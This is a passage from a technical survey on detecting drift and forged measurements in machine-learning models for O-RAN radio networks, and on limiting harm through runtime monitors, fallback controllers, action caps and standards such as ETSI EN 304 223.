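A model reads measurements x to predict an outcome y. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes covariate drift, a change in the distribution of inputs P(x), from concept drift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(y | x). It notes that the terms vary between papers. Both kinds of drift can happen together.

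A stadium concert changes the mix of inputs to the traffic-steering xApp's model. Far more phones are active than usual, but each one loads the cell as it always did. If the training data included crowds, the model's forecasts may still be accurate.

A software upgrade can change the relationship between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. Suppose a base station's new scheduler packs traffic more efficiently, so that 40 active phones now produce a load of 55% instead of 70%. The inputs look normal, but the load forecasts are 15 percentage points too high.

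In other cases only the reports change. A broken counter may stick at 30% while the real load rises and falls, or an intruder on the E2 link may change a reported 30% to 80%. The model receives only the reports, as does any monitor that uses the same data. A stuck counter can therefore look like a change in the inputs, and a careful forgery can look like a change in what the inputs imply. Statistical tests are good at detecting changes but poor at identifying their cause.

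### Comparing two distributions

One way to detect a change is to compare recent readings with those in the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes, for every value v, the share of old readings at or below v, written F(v), and the same share of new readings, G(v). It then takes the largest gap:

D = max |F(v) − G(v)|

With n old readings and m new ones, the test raises an alarm if

D > c √((n + m) / (nm))

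The constant c sets the false-alarm rate, and is about 1.95 for a rate of 0.1%. Suppose the operator compares 200 evening load readings from the training data with 200 from this week:

| Load | Training readings at or below it | This week's readings at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| 40% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 60% | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| 80% | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

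If no other load has a larger gap, D is 0.30. The limit is 1.95 × √(400 / 40,000) = 0.195, so the test raises an alarm. With only 50 readings in each group, the limit would be 0.39 and the same gap would not raise one. With 100,000 in each, the limit would be below 0.01 and the test would flag differences too small to affect any decision, so the operator should also set a minimum gap worth investigating. The formula assumes independent readings, but load readings taken a minute apart are correlated, so the real false-alarm rate will be above 0.1%.

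Comparing a model's inputs over time cannot reveal a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. In the second test period, the share of its warnings that proved correct fell sharply. Neither a comparison of the input distributions nor a count of missing values explained the fall.

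### Adding up the errors

Once the true outcomes are known, the operator can monitor the forecast errors directly. A running sum catches a lasting deterioration that no single error would reveal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here eₜ is the size of the latest error, k is an allowance a little above the normal error, and h is the alarm threshold. If the xApp's forecasts are normally off by about 4 points, the operator might choose k = 6 and h = 15:

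| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (points) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 17 |

The alarm comes at the eighth forecast, although no error has exceeded the 10 points the example contract allows. A single error of 20 points would raise the sum only to 14 and would not trigger the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

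*Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) applies the closely related Page–Hinkley test to radio data. Neither method is best in every case, and an operator can combine them by running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the errors instead of the inputs.

### 240 false alarms a day

If an operator tests 10,000 cells every hour, it runs 240,000 tests a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 240 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 40 hours of staff time. If five cells a day have a real problem and the test catches all five, only about one alarm in 49 is genuine, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

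A stricter threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001% leaves 2.4 false alarms a day. In the example with 200 readings, it raises the limit on D only from 0.195 to about 0.247, though the test then misses some smaller shifts. Another option is to keep the original threshold and wait for two alarms in a row, which would give one false alarm every four days if successive tests were independent. They usually aren't, because unusual traffic that causes a false alarm at 18:00 may well continue until 19:00.

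Real networks also produce alarms in clusters. Armstrong (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN*, measured how cells move together in production data from four operators. Within a reporting period, the average over a group of cells carried only as much evidence as 6 to 14 independent cells would. Even a weak correlation has this effect. If every pair of cells has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand cells are worth

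1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent ones. Five hundred alarms on a public holiday may therefore have a single cause, and the operator should group them before anyone starts investigating cell by cell.

Group averages alone are not enough to detect isolated faults. If one cell in a hundred jumps by 50 points, the average moves by only half a point. Armstrong, who works at Ericsson, recommends testing individual cells for these faults.

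### Four years of drift and retraining

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) studied a large US carrier's daily measurements from up to 898 base stations in and around one city, taken between January 2018 and March 2022. The team, which included Verizon engineers, forecast six key performance indicators (KPIs), such as data volume and dropped calls, 180 days ahead.

Every type of model that Liu and colleagues tried for data volume got worse at the same times. Errors jumped in April 2020, when lockdown changed where people used their phones, fell later that year, and climbed again from March 2021. Training on a year of data gave much the same pattern as training on two weeks. Liu and colleagues attribute the drift partly to people's behaviour, but also to software upgrades, new equipment and changes in how the carrier defined its KPIs.

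They then retrained a model at fixed intervals, each time on the latest 14 days of data, and compared its average error with that of a model they never retrained:

| Interval | Retrainings | Data volume | Throughput | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40% | −27% | +48% | 0% |
| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −21% | −1% | +3% |
| 90 days | 13 | −17% | −19% | +8% | +42% |
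| 180 days | 6 | −12% | −15% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2% | −11% | −6% | +6% |

Weekly retraining greatly improved forecasts of volume and throughput, although the comparison exaggerates the benefit because the unchanged model was more than three years old by the end. It made forecasts of dropped calls much worse. Dropped calls come in bursts, so two weeks of data may contain hardly any bad days, or far too many, and the new model learns from an unrepresentative sample.

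LEAF, Liu and colleagues' method, retrains a model only after a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a change in its errors. It finds the range of measurements where the model does worst, discards some old records, and draws extra training records from that range. On a fixed set of 412 base stations, LEAF cut one model's volume error by 33% with 28 retrainings, while monthly retraining cut it by 30% with 39.

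The LEAF paper's results are more mixed than its claim that LEAF consistently outperforms simpler retraining. Retraining on the latest data whenever the same test raised an alarm cut the volume error by 32%, almost as much as LEAF did. In the full, growing network, this rule beat the basic version of LEAF on four of the six KPIs. LEAF did better on five of them only when the researchers picked its best setting for each KPI. Most of the benefit for volume seems to come from retraining at all, while LEAF's careful choice of data matters more for some of the erratic KPIs.

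Retraining can also come too early. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) describes a network traffic classifier that deteriorated after a change in the monitoring infrastructure. Retraining only once during such a change may fit the model to a half-finished state, and this classifier had to be retrained several times in a row.

Newer research aims to reduce how often models are retrained. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that decides when an O-RAN traffic forecaster needs retraining. On eight traffic scenarios from the Colosseum emulator, the program learned to retrain about one to three times per run, compared with eight times for a policy of always retraining and about four for a random policy. The paper does not compare the program with a simple rule that retrains whenever the error is above 25%. That rule would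 earn a positive reward at every step, because the program is rewarded for retraining when the error is above 25% and for waiting when it is not.

Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects its output. Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, compute a correction u from the recent errors:

u = Kₚ e + Kᵢ Σe + K_d Δe

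The first term responds to the latest error e, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to the change since the previous one. The researchers tuned the three constants separately for each cell. On traffic data from Milan, to which they had added artificial drift, the correction cut the average error by up to 30%.

Correcting forecasts with reported outcomes is attractive for integrity because the weights stay frozen, so the model keeps its approved hash. But somebody who forges those outcomes can steer the forecasts within minutes, without waiting for retraining. An operator that uses this method should cap the size of the correction and treat its constants as part of the approved model.

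### When the true outcome comes late or never

For models in the core, 3GPP's Release 18 lets an NWDAF monitor accuracy by comparing its predictions with what later happened. If accuracy is poor, the MTLF can supply a new model, or the functions that use the analytics can be warned. For CSI prediction, the phone or the base station computes the similarity score that Huang and colleagues describe.

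How well this works depends on how soon the true value is known. A channel prediction can be checked after a few milliseconds, provided the phone measures the channel at that moment. A forecast of tomorrow's load can be checked after a day, but the forecasts in *LEAF* could not be checked for 180 days. In the meantime, the operator can compare the inputs with the training data, or compare each forecast with a crude one, such as the load at the same hour last week. A large difference is an early warning, though it does not prove that the model is wrong.

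In normal operation, the network never observes some of the outcomes its models predict. A beam-prediction model saves airtime by not measuring every beam, so the operator doesn't learn whether an unmeasured beam would have been better. To check, the operator can have phones measure all the beams, say, one time in a hundred. For positioning, the network can't independently tell where a subscriber's phone is, but it can test the model on devices at surveyed locations. Good results at those locations are weaker evidence that the model is accurate for phones indoors or in other streets.

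Acting on a control model's forecasts can also remove the evidence needed to check them. If the steering xApp correctly predicts congestion and moves phones away, the congestion doesn't happen and the monitor records a large error. When the sleeping-cell model switches a cell off, no counter shows how much traffic the cell would have carried, so a bad decision may leave no recorded error. The operator can address both problems by not acting on a small random share of predictions and scoring the model on those. If the operator does this for 1% of the xApp's congestion forecasts, some users will suffer congestion that the xApp could have prevented, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for learning whether its forecasts are accurate.

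### A detector for forged measurements

Accuracy monitoring is reliable only if the reported outcomes are true. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who falsifies the KPIs that reach the near-real-time RIC, either by altering messages on the E2 interface or by taking over a base-station unit. The paper rates the possible damage as high for traffic steering and energy saving. In energy saving, false values could make the RIC switch off cells that people are using.

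In one experiment, a commercial emulator ran for three hours with three base stations and 50 phones, and six KPIs were recorded for each phone every second. For randomly chosen phones and periods, the real values were replaced with synthetic ones. These came from a normal distribution fitted to each phone's KPIs, with its mean and covariance multiplied by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5. An LSTM was trained to tell real sequences from false ones.

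The detector caught between 62% and 99% of the false data. It caught less when the attacker exaggerated by a smaller factor, but such an attack probably also does less damage. Examining a longer sequence of records improved detection, though waiting for those records gives the attacker more time.

The 99% figure is for one kind of forgery, which the detector was trained on. A real attacker could lower the values instead, or replay genuine measurements from a quiet hour. The synthetic values may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the researchers drew each second's values independently, as their description suggests, the false series would jump about more than real traffic, and the LSTM could have learned to recognise the jumps. Al-Eryani also points out that if an attacker creates real load and phones report it truthfully, there is no forgery to detect.

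Each check took 40 to 50 ms. Alimohammadi and colleagues call this well within the limits of the near-real-time loop, which is true for most xApps but not for one that must act within 10 ms. False alarms are a bigger worry, because with 50 phones checked every second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,800 alarms an hour.

Alimohammadi and colleagues' later multi-layer framework turns the detector into an xApp that collects the reports, checks them and stores them in a database for other xApps. The fastest xApps can bypass it and read the raw reports. The framework's example policy discards every report the detector flags, notifies the administrators if the deviation is moderate or large, and also blocks the base-station unit if the deviation is large.

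Under this policy, a stadium crowd might produce a large enough deviation to get a unit blocked, which would cut the RIC off from the busiest cells in the city. A patient attacker could go unnoticed by producing only small deviations, which don't trigger a notification. Logging every flagged report and requiring a second source of evidence before blocking a unit would be safer.

### Finding the cause

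Some checks are quick enough to run on every alarm. If the hash of the running weights doesn't match the reference value, the operator has found a changed model and can stop looking for drift. If it matches, the operator can check the change log next. An upgrade one hour before the errors began is a strong lead, although an attacker may choose that moment to avoid notice.

The operator then needs measurements that reached it by a route other than E2. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the SMO holds performance, fault and configuration data, and the core network generates session data. An intruder on the E2 link can change the data the RIC receives but not the core's records. So if the RIC receives a load of 80% while the core records light traffic, the report is suspect. The mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because the same traffic takes up more radio capacity when phones have a weak signal.

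Neighbouring cells help show how far the problem extends. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) points out that a fault at one base station affects the accuracy of one model, while a wider change affects many. A crowd should also raise the load in the cells around the stadium. An upgrade should affect cells that run the new software, wherever they are.

| Evidence | Stadium event | Software upgrade | Broken counter | Forged E2 reports |
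|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core traffic records | Rise with the reported load | Normal for the day | Do not follow the reported load | Do not follow the reported load |
| Other cells | Nearby cells change too | Cells with the same software change | Usually no change | Depends on which reports the attacker alters |
| Change log | Nothing | Upgrade shortly before | Often nothing | Nothing |
| Course over time | Ends when the crowd leaves | Lasts | Often stuck at one value | Whatever the attacker chooses |

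A broken counter and a forgery look alike in most of these rows. An engineer can tell them apart by comparing the counter in the base-station unit with the value the RIC received. If the unit shows 30% and the RIC received 80%, something changed the report on the way. If both show 80%, the unit is either faulty or compromised, and reinstalling the counter's software from a trusted copy is a sensible next step. An attacker who controls the unit can also falsify its local log, so the records from the core are more reliable evidence.

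In some cases, the operator will be unable to tell drift from tampering. It should then treat the data as untrusted, at least for training, because excluding a week of genuine data usually does less harm than training on a week of forged data.

### Retraining on manipulated data

Suppose an attacker makes a busy cell's evening load appear as 20% when it is really 60%. The sleeping-cell model predicts 60%, so its recorded errors rise and an alarm goes off. If the alarm starts retraining automatically, the new model learns to predict 20%. Its recorded errors then fall, the alarm clears, and the dashboard shows a successful recovery, but the model now switches the cell off when people need it.

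The usual tests would not stop this. If the tester holds back the last two days of the same week, those days will contain the same forgeries, so the new model will pass with an excellent score. The provenance record will also be accurate, so it won't reveal the forgeries.

Methods that adapt quickly to natural drift can make an attack that uses forged data more effective. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a forecaster that updates its weights gently in normal times and aggressively once a test on its errors detects drift. Forged data would trigger the aggressive updates. *LEAF*, which was designed for natural drift and handles it reasonably well, draws extra training records from the ranges with the largest errors, where forged records would tend to be.

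A slow attack may never set off an alarm. If the operator retrains weekly and compares each week only with the one before, an attacker can raise the reported load by 1% a week and reach 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times the true value within a year. The operator should therefore also compare new data with a fixed reference from a period it trusts. That reference will gradually go out of date even without an attack, so somebody has to review it from time to time.

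3GPP offers a partial safeguard in the core. Its specification says that an NWDAF that receives a list of phones behaving abnormally may delete their data for the period of abnormal behaviour and train a new model without it. This could remove data from the cloned devices that Al Atiiq and colleagues simulated. It could also remove data from a stadium crowd, whose behaviour is abnormal but real, and the model would then never learn to handle crowds.

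More generally, an alarm should start an investigation, and data collected since the change began should stay out of training until the investigation ends. Soundrarajan and colleagues list the possible responses to a failed check as updating the model, undeploying it, replacing it or calling in a human operator. Updating is right only when the operator has good reason to think the change is real.

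When an operator retrains a model, some of the test data should be data that an attacker could not have influenced. For the sleeping-cell model, this could include loads estimated from core traffic records and data from past evenings when crowds were known to be present. If the new model scores much better than the old one on last week's E2 reports but much worse on everything else, either the network has changed suddenly or the reports are false. In either case, a person should review the model before it is released.

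The new version can then run in shadow mode. All six KPIs in *LEAF*'s fixed set of base stations followed a weekly cycle, so the shadow run should last at least a week. Operators need to score the new version's forecasts against trusted counters, because a model that learned from forged reports will look better than the one it is meant to replace if both are scored against those same reports.

*Staged release* limits the damage from problems that earlier checks miss. The operator might give the new version to 100 of its 10,000 cells, then 1,000, then the rest. It should compare the first 100 with similar cells still running the old version, because a before-and-after comparison would not separate the model's effect from that of the weather or a holiday. Cells whose measurements rise and fall together provide less evidence than the same number of independent cells, so running the trial for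 longer may be more useful than adding cells. The operator should choose the cells at random and make the choice hard for outsiders to discover, because an attacker could otherwise avoid affecting those cells until the release is complete.

If the trial goes badly, the operator can restore the previous version from its list of accepted models. This works when the retraining was at fault, but it doesn't help while the forgery continues, because the old version receives the same false reports. In that case, the operator has to stop acting on those reports until it has a source it can trust.

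## Limiting the harm when a model or its inputs are wrong

Any of the six premises can fail without anyone noticing in time. The operator therefore needs controls that limit the damage from a bad decision, whatever its cause. These controls act on the commands sent to the base stations, so they can work before anyone knows what is wrong with the model.

### A monitor and a fallback

In *runtime assurance*, an unverified controller runs the network while a monitor hands control to a verified fallback if it detects danger. The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, and engineers have since developed it mainly for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

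With this design, the operator has to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which are much smaller than the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority to periods when its safety conditions hold.

For the traffic-steering xApp, the fallback could be a hand-written rule that moves phones out of the fullest cell and never into a cell above 70% load. The operator then has to define three regions, each inside the one before (the figures are invented):

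- The *safe region* is where the network must stay. Here it means that no cell's load exceeds 90%.
- The *recoverable region* is where the fallback can still keep the network safe. Handovers already under way can add 3 points after the fallback takes over, so the limit is 87%.
- The *trigger set* is where the learned xApp may stay in control. A compromised xApp could raise a cell's load by 5 points a second, and the monitor needs two seconds to get measurements and switch. The limit is therefore 87 − 10 = 77%.

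If the operator set the trigger at 90%, the load could reach 100% before the fallback took over. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat every safe state as recoverable. But with a low trigger, the fallback takes over on more ordinary evenings, and the operator loses the benefit of the model. Cutting the delay to one second would let the operator raise the trigger to 82%.

The fallback also has to be strong enough to prevent an overload. If new traffic adds 6 points a second and the fallback can move out only 4, the cell overflows even if the monitor switches on time. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more authority than the learned controller, since it may have to undo what that controller did. The fallback's code and credentials therefore need stricter protection than the xApp's.

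The operator also needs a rule for returning control to the xApp. If the xApp regains control as soon as the load drops below 77%, a compromised xApp can push the load up again, and control will alternate between the xApp and the fallback. A lower threshold for returning control, with a limit on how many times the xApp may regain it before someone investigates, would prevent this.

When a model runs inside the base station, there is less time to switch to a fallback. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes a dApp platform that keeps the conventional processing path in place and can restore an earlier model on a running cell. According to the paper's comparison, earlier dApp work left the fallback to whoever integrated the application.

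### Caps and human approval

A *shield* leaves the learned controller in place but checks each action and changes the unsafe ones. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) contrasts this with Simplex, which replaces the controller.

The simplest shield is a cap on each change, which *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds into a program between xApps and the base station. The xApps submit targets, such as a data rate or an energy limit, and the program calculates the command. In the paper's simulation, a user's share of the radio capacity could change by at most 25 percentage points per one-second step, and the power for that user by at most 0.25 watts. When the program reconfigured cells, it could switch at most one on or off and move at most three users.

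A cap on each step slows a bad controller but may not stop it. With a cap of 25 percentage points a step, a user's share can still fall from 100% to zero in four seconds. The operator should also cap the total over a longer period. For example, a limit of 20 handovers a minute would hold the steering xApp to 1,200 an hour instead of 36,000.

Physical limits alone are not enough either. The simulation had four cells, 20 users and four xApps, and the researchers corrupted the xApps' targets to varying degrees. Three users had a guaranteed data rate:

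| How the system handled the targets | Steps that broke a physical limit | Steps that broke a rate guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the most demanding ones directly | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Scaled the same commands down to fit the physical limits | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

Scaling every command down also takes capacity from users with guaranteed rates. xTRUCE never relaxes the guarantees or the physical limits, and instead gives up the xApps' targets in an order the operator sets. Its perfect score is partly due to the test, which excluded simulated conditions where the guaranteed rates were unachievable. The safety proof likewise assumes that a safe command always exists.

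The calculation can also run late. On a testbed with one real radio cell and four 5G devices, 58 of 540 calculations took longer than the 100 ms allowed. xTRUCE then repeated the last command if it still met the limits, and otherwise used a conservative one. In a simulation with six cells and 30 users, 29% of steps ended without a new optimised command, so the method would need to become faster before it could cover a city.

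Human approval is even slower. Someone who takes 30 seconds per decision can review 120 commands an hour, so approval is best reserved for rare, far-reaching commands, such as switching off ten cells at once or raising a cap. The approver should also see traffic records from the core, in case someone has forged the RIC's measurements.

### Applications that work against each other

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two control applications that each worked properly alone. One protected a slice's latency by enlarging the slice's quota of resource blocks. The other saved energy by reducing the total number of blocks when some were idle. Each larger quota left more blocks idle, so the energy application cut the total, latency rose, and the latency application requested more blocks.

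Their arbiter accepts a change only if the result stays within fixed limits, the change is large enough to matter, and no application has changed the same setting within a set waiting time. The waiting time must be longer than a change takes to appear in the measurements, so that no application reacts to outdated data. If two requests conflict, the arbiter chooses the one that restores a service guarantee.

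The arbiter cut the average swing in the total from 8.4 resource blocks to 0.4, out of 51. The throughput shortfall in the other slice fell from 40–55% to 0.3%. The protected slice met its latency target no more often than before, so the benefit went to the other slice. The evidence is limited because the test used one cell with a simulated radio link. Also, without the arbiter, the swing recurred under a second burst of load in only three of five runs. Both applications followed simple hand-written rules, which suggests that verifying each learned model separately would not prevent this kind of failure.

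Conflicts between xApps are easiest to find when both set the same parameter, and harder to find when they set different parameters that affect the same KPI. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that, when a KPI misses its target, identifies the xApps whose settings affect it, then applies a priority order or calculates a compromise. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), existing O-RAN methods mostly follow fixed rules, and may suppress an action or reverse a configuration after performance has dropped.

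Belter and Głąbowski also point out that an acceptable decision can become unacceptable when another application changes the network. Suppose the arbiter lets the steering xApp move phones into cell 12, and an energy-saving rApp then puts cell 12 to sleep. The permission should record that it depends on cell 12 being on, and lapse when the cell goes to sleep.

### True reports that mislead

A cap on handovers can be enforced by counting commands, but a trigger at 77% load works correctly only if the load measurement is accurate. xTRUCE assumes that E2 measurements give the RIC the state of the network. Al-Eryani finds a similar assumption in published guarantees for runtime assurance, which require that the monitor either has the true state or makes random errors with known limits or rates. Errors introduced by an attacker have no known rate because the attacker chooses them.

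The attacker also doesn't have to forge anything. Suppose someone puts twenty phones in metal boxes near a base station. Each phone correctly reports a weak signal. If the xApp responds by moving phones to the next cell, every signature, token and attestation check still passes, because the senders are genuine and the messages are unaltered.

The harm depends on what the attacker has changed. If the attacker's phones download large files, the cell really is full, and the monitor correctly switches to the fallback. When Al-Eryani simulated this by adding traffic in one cell, the network stayed safe with up to 2.0 extra sessions per period but not with 5.0, because the fallback could not remove load fast enough. The monitor's load readings were correct throughout, so the remedy is more capacity or a stronger fallback.

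The boxed phones report accurately on themselves, but their reports contain little information about other phones in the cell, so the cell's average becomes misleading. Al-Eryani describes such averages as neither forgeable nor trustworthy. Limiting each subscriber's weight in the average would reduce the effect, though an attacker could use more phones.

### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

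Suppose three sensors measure one cell's load, and at most one of them is wrong. They read 60%, 60% and 95%. The load must be 60%, because if it were 95%, two sensors would be wrong. With only two sensors, reading 60% and 95%, we couldn't tell which was right. In general, tolerating q wrong sensors requires 2q + 1 sensors in total, so that at least one is left after removing any 2q.

Sensors in a radio network measure different cells, but load that leaves one cell arrives in its neighbours, so readings from one cell over time also carry information about others. Al-Eryani's theorem, from October 2026, extends the counting rule to this case. It assumes an attacker who controls the learned controller and can make up to q measurement channels read anything. A monitor that switches only when the safety-relevant quantity leaves the trigger set can then guarantee safety if and only if the remaining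 channels still determine that quantity, whichever 2q channels are removed.

The formal version uses a linear model of the network:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + a(k)

Here x lists how far each cell's load is from its target, and A describes how those differences persist and spread. The controller's commands are u, and w is a small disturbance. The monitor receives the measurements y, to which the attacker adds a on at most q channels. A matrix H picks out the safety-relevant quantity, and the network is safe while every entry of Hx stays within a limit. The theorem's condition is

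N(A, C₋Γ) ⊆ ker H for every set Γ of 2q channels

C₋Γ is C without the channels in Γ. The set N(A, C₋Γ) contains every difference in the loads that never shows on the remaining channels, and ker H contains every difference that leaves the safety-relevant quantity unchanged. The condition therefore requires that any difference that the remaining channels do not show is harmless. With three sensors on one cell, removing two leaves one that still shows any change in load, so the condition holds for q = 1.

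If the condition fails and a compromised controller can make the hidden change, no monitor that reads only these channels can both keep the network safe and avoid interrupting a controller that is behaving safely.

The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, instant switching and a fixed set of corrupted channels. For noisy measurements, Al-Eryani proposes a monitor that considers every state consistent with the readings and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. This monitor keeps the network safe even when the condition fails, but it may switch when nothing is wrong. To avoid needless switching, it needs

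m ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

The margin m measures how visible the least visible safety-relevant change remains after any 2q channels are removed. The noise limit is v, the trigger is τ, and τ₀ is the highest level at which the operator wants the learned controller to keep running. On the paper's model network, m is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the monitor tolerates noise up to about 0.046 on the model's scale. An attacker who can push the network to the trigger can still force a switch at any time.

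### Where to put trusted counters

The model network is a ring of six cells with six measurement channels derived from phone reports and two counters inside base stations. The number of corrupted channels it tolerates depends on what the monitor has to know:

| Safety-relevant quantity | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Load of every cell | 1 |
| Load of one cell, or of two on opposite sides | 2 |
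| Load of three adjacent or three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load | 3 |

The highest number is not the best choice for every application. Total load may be a sensible safety condition for an energy-saving application, but an xApp that steers traffic between cells can overload one of them without changing the total.

Trusted counters make a larger difference. A base station computes these itself, for example by counting admitted connections or the resource blocks in use. Phones can raise the counts by creating real traffic, but they cannot falsify them. With three trusted counters, the network tolerates two corrupted channels if any channel could be corrupted. If only phone-derived channels could be corrupted, it tolerates the corruption of all six, because the three counters determine every cell's load on their own and the monitor can ignore the phones. With two counters, in the arrangement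 the paper uses throughout, the network tolerates one corrupted channel in either case.

The position of the counters matters as much as their number. On this ring, two counters in neighbouring cells allowed two corrupted channels anywhere, while two on opposite sides allowed only one. This result is specific to the ring, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation for its own network. Al-Eryani provides a faster method that handled 500 cells in about three minutes.

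This is a single-author preprint, and Al-Eryani tested it only on modelled networks. The mathematics showing that the condition is sufficient comes from an established result on corrupted sensors by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), so the general rule is more credible than the exact numbers. When Al-Eryani estimated the ring's model from its own data, an error of 0.14% changed the tolerable number from 1 to 3, although the margin barely moved. An operator should therefore require a minimum margin and not rely on the count alone. The results also do not cover an attacker who controls the base station and could falsify the trusted counters.

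Checking whether applications' reports agree does not replace independent measurements. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five software agents by how well their reports agree. The monitor cut the score of an agent that was simply wrong from 1.00 to 0.02. But when false measurements misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe region. Similarly, a detector trained on falsified KPIs cannot distinguish between two situations that produce identical readings.

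### What safe control costs

Much of the work on safe learning for radio networks concerns antenna tilt, which changes the area a cell covers. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the risk of worse service had kept reinforcement learning for tilt out of real networks. Its method learns from records of a safe existing controller and aims to guarantee an improvement on it. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that continuously compares learned controllers with safe ones before choosing tilt changes, and reports better performance than the safe controller alone. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić at Ericsson, 2021) demonstrates a tool that lets a user choose safety rules in a formal language and blocks actions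 that would break them.

Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, measured the cost of a fallback on a 4G and 5G testbed. A learned controller for each of three slices allocated capacity in the radio network, the core, the links and the servers. The fallback was a rule-based controller. A day had 96 decision periods, and the average cost (a measure of missed performance) could not exceed 5%, which gives a daily allowance of 96 × 0.05 = 4.8. The system switched to the fallback for the rest of the day when

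cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ 4.8

Here μ is the predicted cost of using the fallback for the rest of the day, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and η sets how cautious the system is. If the cost so far is 3.0, μ is 1.0, σ is 0.5 and η is 2, the sum is 5.0 and the fallback takes over.

These are the averages while the controllers were still learning:

| Switching rule | Capacity used | Violations of the service agreement |
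|---|---|---|
| Switch on the prediction | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switch only after exceeding the allowance | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switch | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Switch on a prediction with large random errors | 52.91% | 1.03% |

Switching on a good prediction did not increase capacity use on average, although in one example it raised a slice's use from about 20% to 35%. With a bad prediction, the system used about as much capacity as the rule-based controller alone (52.18%) but violated more agreements than with a good one. The prediction errors were random, but an attacker who could corrupt the measurements used to make the prediction might have a similar effect.

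Runtime protection may even improve performance in normal conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) tested it on three learned controllers outside radio, including one that chooses video quality. Protection removed 79–85% of the performance gap in the hardest conditions the paper found and 19–36% in normal conditions.

None of these tests measures the cost in a commercial network. *OnSlicing* used stationary phones and compressed each 15-minute decision period into five seconds. In that test, the learned controllers used 20.19% of capacity after training, while the rule-based fallback needed about 2.6 times as much. If an operator sells the difference to other customers or switches off the equipment that provides it, the fallback may not have enough capacity when it takes over.

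## Standards, certification and law

An operator can set up most of these controls itself, but it buys many of its models from vendors, and what a vendor delivers depends partly on what standards and laws require. The relevant documents fall into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Who has to follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | ETSI's TR 104 051 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Specification | ETSI's EN 304 223, O-RAN's security requirements | Anyone who claims to conform or has agreed to in a contract | Usually the vendor or its customer |
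| Certification scheme | GSMA's NESAS | Vendors that enter it, often because customers ask | Auditors and test laboratories |
| Law | EU AI Act | Everyone within its scope | Regulators |

Even a mandatory requirement (a "shall") in a voluntary specification binds only those who have chosen or agreed to conform to it.

The study closest to this subject is TR 104 051, which ETSI published in June 2025. It covers security and privacy problems specific to AI in telecom uses such as network optimisation, planning and automated security operations. It can use verbs such as "should" and "may" but not "shall", so it sets no requirements for a vendor to meet or violate. An operator can use it as a list of threats to raise with a vendor.

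### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, applies to AI in any industry. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and the press reported it in January 2026. It has 13 principles in five phases:

- Secure design (principles 1–4) covers staff training, design against attack, risk assessment and human oversight.
- Secure development (5–9) covers assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing.
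- Secure deployment (10) covers what users need to know.
- Secure maintenance (11–12) covers updates and monitoring.
- Secure end of life (13) covers the disposal of data and models.

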